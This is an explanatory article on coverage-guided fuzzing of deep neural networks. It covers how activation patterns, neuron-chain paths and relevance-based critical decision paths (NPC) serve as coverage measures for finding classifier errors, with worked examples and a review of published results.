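# Guided fuzzing of deep neural networks to exercise chosen internal paths

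## How fuzzing works and why neural networks need their own measure of coverage

In coverage-guided fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer tests software by running it on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. It records what each input exercised inside the software and uses that record to decide which inputs to build on. Since 2018 researchers have adapted the method to deep neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind image classifiers and language models. A network fuzzer repeatedly changes an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, and keeps the versions that produce new patterns of internal activity. Some variants pick a particular pattern and change the input to bring the network's activity closer to it. Researchers hope that unusual internal activity is correlated with wrong answers, so that searching for it also finds mistakes that an ordinary test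 set misses. They still disagree about how far this is true.

### Fuzzing an ordinary program

A fuzzer for ordinary programs starts with a seed, a sample input such as a small image file. It mutates the seed at random, for example by flipping some bits, deleting a block or splicing two files together, then runs the program on the result and watches for a crash or a hang. A blind fuzzer only repeats these steps. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code ran. If a mutated file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer adds the file to the corpus, the growing collection of inputs that it mutates further.

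LLVM's *libFuzzer* manual, which documents one of the two best-known fuzzers, shows the benefit of feedback with a toy program. The program crashes only on an input that starts with "HI!", and it checks the characters one at a time, moving to the next only if the previous one matches. A blind fuzzer guessing three bytes has one chance in about 16.8 million (256 cubed) on each try. With feedback, the fuzzer can find the characters one at a time. When an input starting with H passes the first check and reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it, so later mutations only need to supply the I. In the manual's log, the fuzzer stored new inputs at tries 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696 and then hit the crash.

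Those checks are branches, points where the code goes one way or another depending on the data. The path of an input is the whole sequence of steps that the program takes on it. A fuzzer could in principle keep every input with a new path, but the number of possible paths grows far too fast. Twenty independent yes-or-no branches in a row already allow more than a million. AFL++'s *Technical Details* describes the coarser rule used by AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), the other well-known fuzzer. AFL adds a few instructions at each branch point to record edges, which are jumps from one block of code to the next. A run through blocks A, B, C, D and E uses the edges AB, BC, CD and DE. A run through A, B, C, A and E adds CA and AE, so AFL keeps that input. If another run loops through A, B and C several times before finishing with D and E, its path is new but its edges are not, so AFL would discard the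 input if it recorded only edges. AFL also counts roughly how often each edge is used, in ranges (once, twice, three times, four to seven, and so on up to 128 or more), and treats a move from one range to another as new behaviour. AFL++'s user guide, *Afl Fuzz Approach*, uses "path" as shorthand for a test case that triggers a new execution pattern, so fuzzing tools use the word more loosely than a programming textbook would.

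AFL's developer tested the benefit of coverage feedback on GNU patch, a utility that applies edits to text files. Starting from a dummy text file that exercised 163 edges, blind fuzzing reached 265 edges, while the full AFL rule reached 2,597 in a comparable number of runs. In another trial, which started from a valid input and allowed only simple sequential changes, blind fuzzing reached 1,409 edges and found no crashes, while AFL reached 2,040 and found one. AFL's advantage in edges reached was roughly tenfold in the first trial but less than one and a half times in the second. These results cover only one program and come from notes that the AFL++ project marks as outdated, but they suggest that the benefit of guidance depends a good deal on the seeds and mutations used with it.

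### Layers, neurons and weights

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a row of small computing units called neurons. A neuron takes the numbers coming out of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The commonest such function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero:

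z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and output = max(0, z)

A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no constant outputs 5 for the inputs 3 and 1, because the weighted sum is 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. For the inputs 1 and 3 the sum is −1, and the neuron outputs 0 because the sum is negative. This output is called the neuron's activation. A neuron whose activation is 0 adds nothing to the sums of the neurons after it.

In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixels and the last produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights automatically over many labelled examples until the network's errors on those examples are small, so even the developers mostly don't know what rules the network has learned. Networks vary widely in size. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) counts 268 neurons in LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits,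 and 94,059 in ResNet50, a classifier of general photographs.

### Why code coverage gives almost no guidance

Running AFL or libFuzzer on the program that contains a neural network is unlikely to work well, as Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explained in *TensorFuzz*. In its basic form, a network is a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by an operation applied to every element. The code for those operations may contain plenty of branches, but many of them depend on the size of the matrices, which the network's design fixes in advance, and hardly at all on the values inside. Two inputs will therefore often run the same lines and take the same branches, even though the network behaves differently because the numbers differ. For example, the little neuron above gives 5 for one input and 0 for the other, but the computer multiplies, adds and takes a maximum both times.

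Code coverage gives a guided fuzzer almost no guidance when the target is a neural network. The first seed covers nearly all the code, so mutated inputs reach nothing new and the corpus stops growing. The fuzzer is then mutating inputs blindly, with the added overhead of tracking coverage.

Pei and colleagues had already measured the effect on fifteen networks, including digit and photograph classifiers, steering models for self-driving cars and malware detectors. Ten randomly chosen test inputs executed every line of each network's Python code. Since line coverage reaches its maximum so quickly, it can't be used to distinguish a good test set from a poor one. With the same inputs, neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one input drives above a threshold, never exceeded 33.1%, and for one photograph classifier it was 0.3%. These figures are weaker evidence, because they are low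 partly as a result of a demanding threshold (0.75, with outputs rescaled in some networks to run from 0 to 1). They show only that neuron coverage has room to rise, not that raising it finds faults.

If the code that runs is nearly always the same, the fuzzer has to look at the numbers, and the natural ones to look at are the activations. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) draws the parallel directly: keeping an input because it activates a neuron that no earlier input activated is the counterpart of keeping a file because it takes a new edge. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, matched up the other parts of the process in much the same way:

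| Fuzzing a program | Fuzzing an image classifier |
|---|---|
| The program under test | The trained network |
| A seed file | An image that the network classifies correctly |
| Flipped bits, replaced or spliced blocks | Noise, blur, changed brightness, rotation |
| New code reached | New internal activity |
| A crash | A wrong answer |

The wrong answers in the last row are harder to detect than crashes, so the fuzzer needs a separate rule, called an oracle, to decide what counts as a failure.

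Activations also create a problem opposite to the one they solve. A network has thousands of them, all decimal numbers, and practically any change to an input alters some of them slightly. Odena and Goodfellow pointed out that a fuzzer that treated each new set of activations as new coverage would keep almost every input. That guides the search no better than keeping none, so every usable coverage measure has to group activations that differ only slightly.

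### From DeepXplore to the present

DeepXplore, built at Columbia and Lehigh universities, introduced neuron coverage in 2017. It calculates which way to change an input instead of trying changes at random, so it is not quite a fuzzer. In 2018 Odena and Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, released TensorFuzz, which uses activations to measure coverage in an AFL-style loop. As far as they knew, they were the first to do this for neural networks. DeepHunter appeared the same year and let the tester choose among six coverage measures. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) found 89 papers in the field between October 2017 and April 2025, including work on measuring coverage and on choosing which inputs to label, as well as fuzzing. The number of papers dipped slightly in 2021, which they connect with growing doubts about the reliability of the coverage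 measures, and recovered from 2022. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) still used a modified version of DeepHunter for their experiments in *FuzzInsight*.

### Three procedures that go by the name of random testing

Researchers justify guided fuzzing largely by saying that it beats random testing, but they use "random testing" to mean procedures that have little in common.

One way to generate test inputs is to draw them from noise, choosing every pixel or character at random. The results almost never resemble real data. A 28-by-28 grid of random greys doesn't show a digit, so no answer a digit classifier gives can be right or wrong. Odena and Goodfellow kept some of their mutations close to real images for this reason, remarking that disagreements between two versions of a network are less interesting on "garbage data with no true class".

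Random mutation instead starts from real inputs and alters them at random, without using coverage to decide which results to keep. AFL++ calls this blind fuzzing, and Xie and colleagues call a tool that does it a dumb fuzzer. Small changes leave the picture recognisable, so the correct answer is usually the same as for the seed. The fuzzer can either keep altered inputs for further mutation or always return to the original seeds, and a results table could label either version "random". Xie and colleagues worry that if a fuzzer keeps uninformative inputs, they will pile up in the queue and bury the interesting ones. Always returning to the seeds avoids this, but the fuzzer then never combines changes over several rounds.

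Random testing can also mean picking existing examples from the test set and leaving them unaltered. Pei and colleagues use the term this way when they report that DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of randomly selected test inputs. This is decent evidence that generated inputs activate neurons that natural data do not. It doesn't show whether coverage feedback helps a fuzzer, because the sampled inputs were not mutated.

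To isolate the effect of coverage feedback, the tester has to compare guided fuzzing with the same generation process, run on the same budget with only the coverage record switched off. This unguided process is random mutation, the baseline in the later comparisons between guided and unguided fuzzing. Odena and Goodfellow did this in one of their 2018 experiments, giving random search as many mutations as the fuzzer.

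### The model and the software that runs it

A trained network needs a deep-learning library to run, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. A bug in the library can affect any network that uses the faulty operation. Because the library is ordinary software, code coverage is a sensible guide for testing it. Testing the model is a separate task. Guo and colleagues exclude library testing from their survey and define a fault in the model as an inference error, an output that differs from the expected one for a given input and task. Such errors can occur even when the library works correctly, because they come from what the network learned. The usual remedy is more training.

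In practice, coding errors are not always clearly separate from other defects. Xie and colleagues note that defects can enter during data collection, in the training program, during the training run, and later during quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits so that the network fits on a phone) or when the network is moved to a different device. Some of these are plainly coding errors. Odena and Goodfellow deliberately gave one of their digit classifiers a badly written error formula that could return a non-number, and used TensorFuzz to search for images that caused this. The bug is in the code, but whether it causes a failure depends on the values passing through the formula, which a record of executed lines does not capture.

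### What the tester needs access to

Coverage measures differ in how much access to the network they need. Guo and colleagues sort the published ones into three groups. White-box measures (13.9%) use the network's weights, or gradients calculated from them, which show how a tiny change in the input affects a neuron's output. DeepXplore, for example, needs gradients. Gray-box measures (73.4%) need only the activations that an input produces, and black-box measures (12.7%) need only the network's inputs and outputs.

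Other researchers define these terms differently, which regularly causes confusion. Vekariya and colleagues class any measure that monitors individual neurons as white-box, because it requires full access to the network's structure. They reserve "gray-box" for measures that read a condensed summary, such as the logits (the raw class scores before they become probabilities). They therefore count plain neuron coverage as white-box, though it uses neither weights nor gradients and so fits Guo and colleagues' definition of gray-box. Checking exactly what a tool reads is safer than relying on its label.

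What a tester can attempt depends on how much of the model they can access. A tester with a copy of the model can read all its internal values. One who can only send inputs over the internet and see the model's outputs can still mutate inputs at random or use a black-box measure, but can't tell which neurons an input activated. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from the logits alone, or from the layer just before them, so a general search can work with less than full access. To follow an input's path through the network, however, the fuzzer has to read activations from the layers along the way.

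## Defining a path as a pattern of active neurons

An ordinary program can take different paths because it contains branches. The closest thing to a branch in a neural network is the ReLU's switch at zero. A neuron is on for an input if its output is above zero, and off otherwise. Writing 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off, in a fixed order, gives the input's activation pattern. The most direct definition of an input's path is this whole pattern, so two inputs take the same path only if they turn on exactly the same neurons.

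Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use an example network with two inputs and two layers of three ReLU neurons. For the input (0, 1), the sums in the first layer are 1, −2 and 1, so the neurons are on, off and on. The second layer receives 1, 0 and 1, and its sums are 3, −2 and 8, so the pattern for both layers is 101 101. For the input (0.1, 0.5), the first layer is again on, off and on, but the sums in the second layer are 2.2, 0.7 and 2.7, so the pattern is 101 111. The two inputs follow different paths because their patterns differ in one of the six neurons.

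### One linear function for each pattern

Once the pattern is known, the network becomes much simpler. A neuron that is on outputs its weighted sum, and a neuron that is off outputs zero, so neither does anything but linear arithmetic. In the first layer, each output is therefore either zero or a formula of the form a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + c. The second layer multiplies those formulas by weights and adds them up, which gives more formulas of the same form. The argument repeats for every later layer. For all the inputs that share a pattern, the whole network thus amounts to one linear function for each output score. (Mathematicians would say "affine" because of the constant c, but most papers on networks say "linear".)

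Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the set of inputs that share a pattern an activation region. They prove that every region is convex, meaning that if two inputs have the same pattern, so does every input on the straight line between them. This is because, within a region, each neuron's condition (its sum is above zero, or it is not) cuts the space along a flat boundary and keeps one side. A tester therefore cannot produce a new pattern by blending two images that share one.

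The comparison with program branches is weaker in one respect, because a program can do something completely different after taking another branch, while the output of a ReLU network doesn't jump at the boundary between two regions. As a neuron switches on, its output rises from zero, so only the slope of the function changes there. Two inputs just on either side of a boundary therefore have different paths but almost the same scores. A new path is a sign that the network is using a different formula, but its behaviour may not be very different.

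### A network with three neurons

The following network is small enough to list every path. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which each take values between 0 and 1 with equal probability, so an input is a random point in a square. Two neurons read the inputs, and a third reads the first two and supplies the output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 0.98)

The first neuron is on above the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the second is on below the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two diagonals cut the square into four triangles, each with an area of 0.25. In the left triangle both neurons are off, in the top one only h₁ is on, in the bottom one only h₂ is on, and in the right one both are on. The third neuron then splits some of these triangles again:

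| Pattern (h₁ h₂ h₃) | Part of the square | Output h₃ | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Left triangle | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100 | Top triangle, except a sliver near (1, 1) | 0 | 0.2499 |
| 010 | Bottom triangle, except a sliver near (1, 0) | 0 | 0.2499 |
| 110 | Right triangle, up to x₁ = 0.99 | 0 | 0.2401 |
| 111 | Right triangle, beyond x₁ = 0.99 | 2x₁ − 1.98 | 0.0099 |
| 101 | Sliver of the top triangle near (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ − 1.98 | 0.0001 |
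| 011 | Sliver of the bottom triangle near (1, 0) | x₁ − x₂ − 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 001 | None | None | 0 |

For pattern 111, both h₁ and h₂ are on, so their sum is (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ − 1. The third neuron turns on when this sum exceeds 0.98, so x₁ must exceed 0.99. The inputs that satisfy this form a strip 0.01 wide at the right edge of the square. At each x₁, the right triangle runs from x₂ = 1 − x₁ up to x₂ = x₁, a height of 2x₁ − 1. The strip is therefore 0.98 high on its left side and 1 high on its right, which gives an average height of 0.99 and an area of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The rest of the right triangle has pattern 110, with a share of 0.25 − 0.0099 = 0.2401.

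Pattern 101 requires h₁ on, h₂ off and x₁ + x₂ − 1 above 0.98. The last condition means x₁ + x₂ > 1.98, which holds only in a small right-angled triangle at the corner (1, 1), with two sides of 0.02 and an area of ½ × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The neuron h₂ is off only in the half of this triangle where x₂ is at least as large as x₁, so pattern 101 has an area of 0.0001, or one input in ten thousand. Pattern 100 covers the rest of the top triangle, an area of 0.25 − 0.0001 = 0.2499. The same calculation at the corner (1, 0) gives the shares of 011 and 010.

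Pattern 001 can't occur. If h₁ and h₂ are both off, the third neuron's sum is 0 + 0 − 0.98, which is negative whatever the input. The University of Waterloo's *W03 Coverage*, a set of lecture slides, notes that an ordinary program's flow chart also usually contains paths that no input can follow, and that these infeasible paths are not a sign of a fault. They do make full coverage hard to define. Here, the best possible test set reaches seven of the eight conceivable patterns, or 87.5%, and the tester has to know that 001 is impossible to know that testing is complete.

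Checking one complete pattern is fairly easy, even in a larger network. Fixing the pattern turns each neuron's condition into a linear inequality in the inputs. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, then either finds an input that satisfies all the inequalities or shows that none exists. The difficulty is that there are so many patterns to check.

The single input (1, 0.5) gives h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0.5 and h₃ = 0.02, so all three neurons are on. With a threshold of zero, this one test brings neuron coverage to 100%, although it exercises only one of the seven possible paths. No later input can raise coverage further, so a fuzzer that relied on neuron coverage would have no basis for keeping an input with pattern 101. Larger networks can have the same problem. Sun and colleagues note that a few training inputs can bring neuron coverage to 100%. This depends on the threshold,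 though, and with a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues' coverage figures stayed low.

A path doesn't determine the network's answer either. Suppose the example network answers "yes" when h₃ is above 0.01 and "no" otherwise. The inputs (0.992, 0.5) and (0.998, 0.5) both have pattern 111, but they give h₃ = 0.004 and h₃ = 0.016, so the first gets "no" and the second gets "yes". Testing one input from each path would therefore not check every answer a path can lead to.

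Hanin and Rolnick also distinguish activation regions from linear regions, which are the areas where the network computes different linear functions, though papers often treat the two as the same. In the example, four patterns (000, 100, 010 and 110) all give an output of zero, so the seven activation regions make up only four linear regions. Counting patterns can therefore overstate how many different linear functions a network computes. Hanin and Rolnick show that the two counts are very similar for most choices of weights, so the gap in this small network is larger than a tester should usually expect.

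### How many patterns occur in practice

A network with N neurons has at most 2^N patterns, because each neuron is either on or off. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many of these actually occur. For a single layer of ReLU neurons there is an exact answer, because each neuron draws one straight cut through the input space. With N neurons, n inputs and cuts in general position (no two parallel, no three through one point, and so on), the number of regions is

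C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of N. Three neurons and two inputs give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The example network also has seven regions, although it has two layers and the formula doesn't strictly apply to it. In deeper layers the cuts bend where they meet the cuts of earlier neurons. The boundary of h₃, for instance, follows x₁ + x₂ = 1.98 in the top triangle, turns to run straight down along x₁ = 0.99 in the right one, and turns again in the bottom one.

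Bent cuts can cross each other many more times than straight ones, so the maximum number of patterns grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number is far smaller when the weights are random. If a network has more neurons (N) than inputs (n), the average is at most roughly N^n / n!, whatever the depth. They explain the result with a one-input network, where the pattern changes only when the varying input makes some neuron's sum cross zero. To produce a huge number of patterns, a typical neuron would have to switch on and off repeatedly, which requires either very steep sums or very precise coordination between weights and constants. Random starting weights rarely provide either, and both appear hard to learn through training.

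Hanin and Rolnick then counted the regions in small trained networks by adding neurons one at a time and recording which existing regions each new neuron cut. A network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons could have 2^96 patterns, or about 7.9 × 10²⁸. The formula predicts 96² / 2 = 4,608, and the networks started training with about that many. They also trained the networks to memorise random labels for random points, a task on which extra regions should help, but the number rose by no more than a small constant factor. In networks trained on handwritten digits, they counted the regions along lines and flat slices through the space of images, and the counts also stayed close to the prediction.

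This is good evidence that small networks use few of the available patterns when the input has two dimensions. The evidence is weaker for image classifiers, because the number of inputs is the exponent in the formula. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a network with 96 neurons has fewer neurons than inputs, and the theorem then gives an upper limit of 2^96, the same as the simple count. The slices don't show how many patterns such a network uses overall, since a flat slice through a 784-dimensional space misses nearly all of its regions. The theorem also depends on assumptions about gradients and constants that training could in principle break, and Hanin and Rolnick hadn't checked the proof for convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

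### A path as a chain of neurons

A pattern over all the neurons is very detailed, so some researchers use shorter pieces of it, as Wang and colleagues did in *DeepPath* (2019). Guo and colleagues describe a path in DeepPath as a sequence of neurons through connected layers, each either activated or not. A test covers a "state path" if it puts the neurons of the sequence into exactly those states.

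DeepPath has three coverage criteria, each with a length l, the number of neurons in a chain. Going by their names, l-length activated path coverage counts the chains in which every neuron is on, and l-length full state path coverage counts every combination of on and off neurons along each chain. The third, l-length output activated path coverage, appears to count the chains that reach the output layer with every neuron on.

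The example network has two chains of length two, h₁→h₃ and h₂→h₃. The input (1, 0.5) turns on every neuron, so it gives full activated path coverage, just as it gave full neuron coverage. The full state criterion is much stricter because it counts each chain's four possible states separately (both neurons on, both off, or either one on alone), which makes eight state paths. A single input can put each chain into only one state, so (1, 0.5) covers two of the eight, or 25%.

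Covering the remaining states as well takes at least four inputs, and four are enough if their patterns are 000, 110, 101 and 011. The two rarest patterns, 011 and 101, must be among them because the state "h₁ off, h₃ on" occurs only in 011 and "h₂ off, h₃ on" only in 101. Using chains therefore rewards a fuzzer for finding behaviour that neuron coverage does not measure, although a test set can meet the full state criterion and still miss three of the seven activation patterns.

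Short chains also keep the number of paths manageable. A fully connected network with three layers of 32 neurons has 2 × 32² = 2,048 chains of length two and 8,192 state paths, compared with 2^96 conceivable patterns. With chains of length three, there are 262,144 state paths. The number becomes hard to manage again when layers are wide, since two neighbouring layers of 4,096 neurons have about 67 million state paths of length two.

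Guo and colleagues distinguish syntactic paths like these from criteria that use weights or gradients to trace how neurons depend on each other. DeepPath counts a neuron as on whether its output is 0.0001 or 100, and whether or not it affects the answer. A critical decision path includes only the neurons that contribute most to the output. Other criteria that Guo and colleagues class as path-wise don't record on and off states. Surprise coverage, for example, measures how far an input's activations differ from those of the training data.

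### Networks with smooth activation functions

The on/off definition relies on the ReLU having a corner at zero. Hanin and Rolnick extend it to any activation function made of straight pieces. Each neuron gets the number of the piece its sum falls on, instead of 1 or 0, and the network is still linear for each pattern. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of removing them, has two pieces. The hard sigmoid, which is flat, then sloping, then flat again, has three, so N such neurons have up to 3^N patterns.

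Smooth activation functions have no separate pieces to define "on" and "off". The ordinary sigmoid's output is always strictly between 0 and 1, so a rule that calls every output above zero "on" would give all inputs the same pattern. The tester has to choose a higher threshold. Guo and colleagues mention 0.5 and 0.75 as examples for neuron coverage, and such a threshold also turns a sigmoid network's outputs into a pattern of ones and zeros. GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models, is positive exactly when its input sum is positive, so zero still works as a threshold. However, an "off" GELU neuron can still affect the next layer, since it outputs about −0.16 for a sum of −1.

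A threshold allows each neuron to be recorded as on or off, but inputs with the same pattern no longer share a linear function, and the borders between patterns depend on the tester's choice of threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, sigmoid neurons with sums of −0.1 and 0.1 are recorded differently, although their outputs are 0.475 and 0.525. A sum of 3 gives an output of 0.953 but is recorded the same way as a sum of 0.1. A badly placed threshold can also make a neuron's recorded state the same for every input. In the three-neuron example, h₃ never exceeds 0.02, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would always be off, and the three patterns in which it is on would disappear. Dividing each neuron's output into more than two ranges reduces this problem, but k ranges per neuron increase the number of conceivable patterns to k^N.

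### Why full path coverage is out of reach

Even the 96-neuron digit classifier has too many paths to test. Its first layer has 32 neurons and 784 inputs. Because there are fewer neurons than inputs, the exact formula for one layer gives every combination, which is 2^32 or about 4.3 billion patterns before counting the later layers. Some of these may need pixel values darker than black or brighter than white, so the number for real images could be lower. The upper limit for the whole network is 2^96 paths, which would take about 2.5 trillion years to test at a billion tests a second with no repeats. For ResNet50, which has 94,059 neurons, the upper limit has more than 28,000 digits. No one knows how many of those patterns are possible, so a tester couldn't calculate the percentage covered.

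Real data occupy very little of this space. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) found that almost every linear region contains at most one training example, across a variety of networks with ReLU-like activations. Nearly every training input therefore has its own path, and 60,000 training images would exercise close to 60,000 paths. Exact path coverage would then mostly count the different inputs in the test set. A fuzzer that kept every input with a new pattern would probably keep far too many, although a slightly altered image will sometimes have the same pattern as its seed, because the two are closer than two training images are to each other.

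The patterns are still informative when compared with one another. He and colleagues recovered the correct classes fairly well on both training and test data using simple methods, including one that labels an input by the examples with the most similar patterns. This is a reason to group similar paths instead of treating every slightly different path as new. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that the groups are hard to choose, because a coarse criterion misses some of the network's decision logic, while a very fine one requires a huge number of inputs, many of which trigger nearly the same logic.

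## Defining a path by the neurons that decide the output

In *NPC*, Xie and colleagues define an input's critical decision path as a set of neurons in each layer, chosen by their contribution to the network's answer. They built two coverage criteria from these paths, called Neuron Path Coverage, partly because studies had found little link between earlier criteria and faults.

### Tracing a score back through the layers

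To measure each neuron's contribution, Xie and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method for explaining which pixels led to a classifier's answer. It starts with the score of the predicted class and divides that score among the neurons in the previous layer. Each neuron's share is its relevance. The method then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, and continues back to the input, keeping the total the same in every layer.

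Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, had already used relevance propagation for a coverage criterion. They give this rule for fully connected layers:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / (Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ + ε) ] × Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight from j to neuron k in the next layer, Rₖ is the relevance of k, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron gets a large share of the relevance if it is strongly active and has large weights to relevant neurons.

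Suppose the last hidden layer has three neurons with activations 2, 1 and 3, and their weights to the score for "cat" are 4, −1 and 1. They contribute 8, −1 and 3 to the score, for a total of 10. If we ignore ε, these contributions are also the neurons' relevance. The second neuron has negative relevance because it lowered the score. If the first neuron got three quarters of its own sum from one earlier neuron and a quarter from another, those two receive 6 and 2 of its relevance.

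### Choosing the critical neurons

In each layer, Xie and colleagues select neurons with positive relevance, from highest to lowest, until their total relevance exceeds α times the score. In the example, α = 0.7 requires a total above 7, so the first neuron is enough. With α = 0.9, the total must exceed 9, so the third neuron is also needed. The second neuron is left out even when α = 1.

The width of a path is the share of neurons it includes, averaged over the layers. A path that is too narrow misses neurons that matter to the output, while one that is too wide includes neurons that nearly every input uses, so it doesn't distinguish one decision from another.

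### Merging the paths of training inputs

Comparing each new input with tens of thousands of training paths would be slow, so Xie and colleagues first condense them. They group the training inputs by predicted class and write each path as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each critical neuron. K-means, a standard clustering method, then splits each class into k clusters of similar paths. For handwritten digits, the clusters matched visible differences in style, such as one cluster of fours that look rather like nines.

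The next step is to merge each cluster into one abstract path. A neuron's weight is the share of the cluster's paths that include it, and the abstract path keeps the neurons whose weight is above β. If a cluster has 100 paths and β is 0.8, a neuron must appear in at least 81 of them. Ten classes with four clusters each give 40 abstract paths.

### Two ways of counting coverage

Structure-based Neuron Path Coverage (SNPC) measures how closely an input's critical neurons match those of the abstract paths for its predicted class. For each layer and each of these abstract paths, it calculates the Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons that the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

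J = |S ∩ Ŝ| / |S ∪ Ŝ|

Suppose an input's critical neurons in one layer are {2, 5, 7, 9} and the abstract path has {2, 5, 8, 9, 11, 12}. They share three neurons (2, 5 and 9) and include seven between them, so J = 3/7, or about 0.43. SNPC divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal buckets. With ten buckets, 0.43 falls in the fifth, which runs from 0.4 to 0.5. With the 200 buckets that Xie and colleagues used, it falls in the 86th. The coverage of a test set is then

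SNPC = number of different buckets filled / (n × k × L × m)

where n is the number of classes, k the number of clusters per class and L the number of layers in the path. Ten classes, four clusters, five layers and 200 buckets make 40,000 buckets in all. One input can fill at most 20 of them, one for each layer of each abstract path in its class.

Guo and colleagues summarise SNPC as the proportion of unique critical decision paths that a test set exercises, but the formula counts degrees of similarity. A test set scores well if its inputs follow the abstract paths to many different degrees, from barely to closely. Full coverage may also be impossible. In a layer of ten neurons, the similarity can take only 32 different values above zero, so at least 168 of the 200 buckets for that layer always stay empty.

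Activation-based Neuron Path Coverage (ANPC) also accounts for how strongly the neurons fire. For each cluster in the predicted class, it finds the training input whose critical path is most similar to the new input's. It then calculates the distance between the two inputs' activations at the abstract path's neurons in each layer, and sorts these distances into buckets. Xie and colleagues used 200 buckets between 0 and 2. The formula for coverage is otherwise the same. Two inputs with identical critical neurons fill the same SNPC buckets but can fill different ANPC buckets.

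### What happens when the critical neurons are set to zero

If a path really contains the neurons behind a decision, switching them off should change the answer, and switching off all the others should not. Xie and colleagues tested this on the training images of five classifiers, all small by the standards of 2026. SADL-1 and SADL-2 are convolutional networks with five and twelve layers. The table gives the results for the α that they chose for each network:

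| Network and images | α | Path width | Answers changed with critical neurons at zero | Answers changed with all others at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.8 | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| SADL-2, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.7 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG16, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.9 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet, house numbers (SVHN) | 0.7 | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
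| VGG16, larger photographs (ImageNet) | 0.7 | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

On CIFAR-10, VGG16 gave the same answer for 99.9% of images when the non-critical neurons, about 82% of each layer, were set to zero. But part of the contrast with zeroing the critical neurons follows from how the paths are built. The critical neurons supply most of the score in every layer, so zeroing them all was almost bound to change the answer. Many of the other neurons were probably off already, and zeroing those has no effect. A fairer comparison would zero an equal number of randomly chosen active neurons, but Xie and colleagues report no such test.

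A second experiment is better evidence. Xie and colleagues ranked the neurons of each path by relevance, split them into fifths and zeroed one fifth at a time. The fifths are the same size and contain only neurons with positive relevance, so every neuron in them is active. In all five networks, zeroing the top fifth changed the most answers and zeroing the bottom fifth changed the fewest. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the figures were 97.9% and 22.6%. SADL-2 is puzzling because zeroing even the top fifth changed only 9.1% of answers, while zeroing the whole path changed 100%. They conclude that all the neurons in its paths are important. The neurons might also duplicate one another, so that most of them must be zeroed before the answers change.

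The method works least well on ImageNet, where no setting of α gave a path that was both narrow and complete. Xie and colleagues used only the first ten of the 1,000 classes, and the network's accuracy was 76.8%. As α rose from 0.7 to 1, the path grew from 41% to 99% of the neurons. At α = 1, two paths from the same class were 99.9% similar and two from different classes were 97.9% similar, so the path contained almost no information about the decision. At α = 0.7, the difference was useful (54.9% against 32.2%), but zeroing the neurons outside the path changed one answer in eight.

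The abstract paths also passed the zeroing test, although every image in a cluster now had to share the same neurons. For SADL-2, the abstract paths contained 5.4% of the neurons. Zeroing those neurons changed 98.2% of predictions, and zeroing all the others changed 1.6%. The 1.6% figure may be misleading because each abstract path belongs to one predicted class, so a network reduced to a "cat" path might predict "cat" for any picture. Running pictures of dogs through the "cat" path would settle this. Xie and colleagues also used results on the zeroing test to choose α, β and k, so the good scores partly reflect tuning.

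### Sensitivity to errors, balance of outputs and running time

Xie and colleagues next asked whether coverage rises when a test set contains more errors. They took 1,000 ordinary test images and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with either natural images that the network got wrong or adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. SNPC and ANPC rose more steadily than the other criteria in most cases. K-multisection coverage, which divides each neuron's usual range of outputs into sections, fell on adversarial examples for three of the five networks. Distance-based surprise coverage responded to adversarial examples but hardly to natural errors.

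These results show the direction of each change but not its size. Before comparing the criteria, Xie and colleagues divided each one's change in coverage by the range of its changes across the test sets. A rise of a hundredth of a percentage point in one criterion's coverage could therefore produce the same curve as a rise of ten points in another's.

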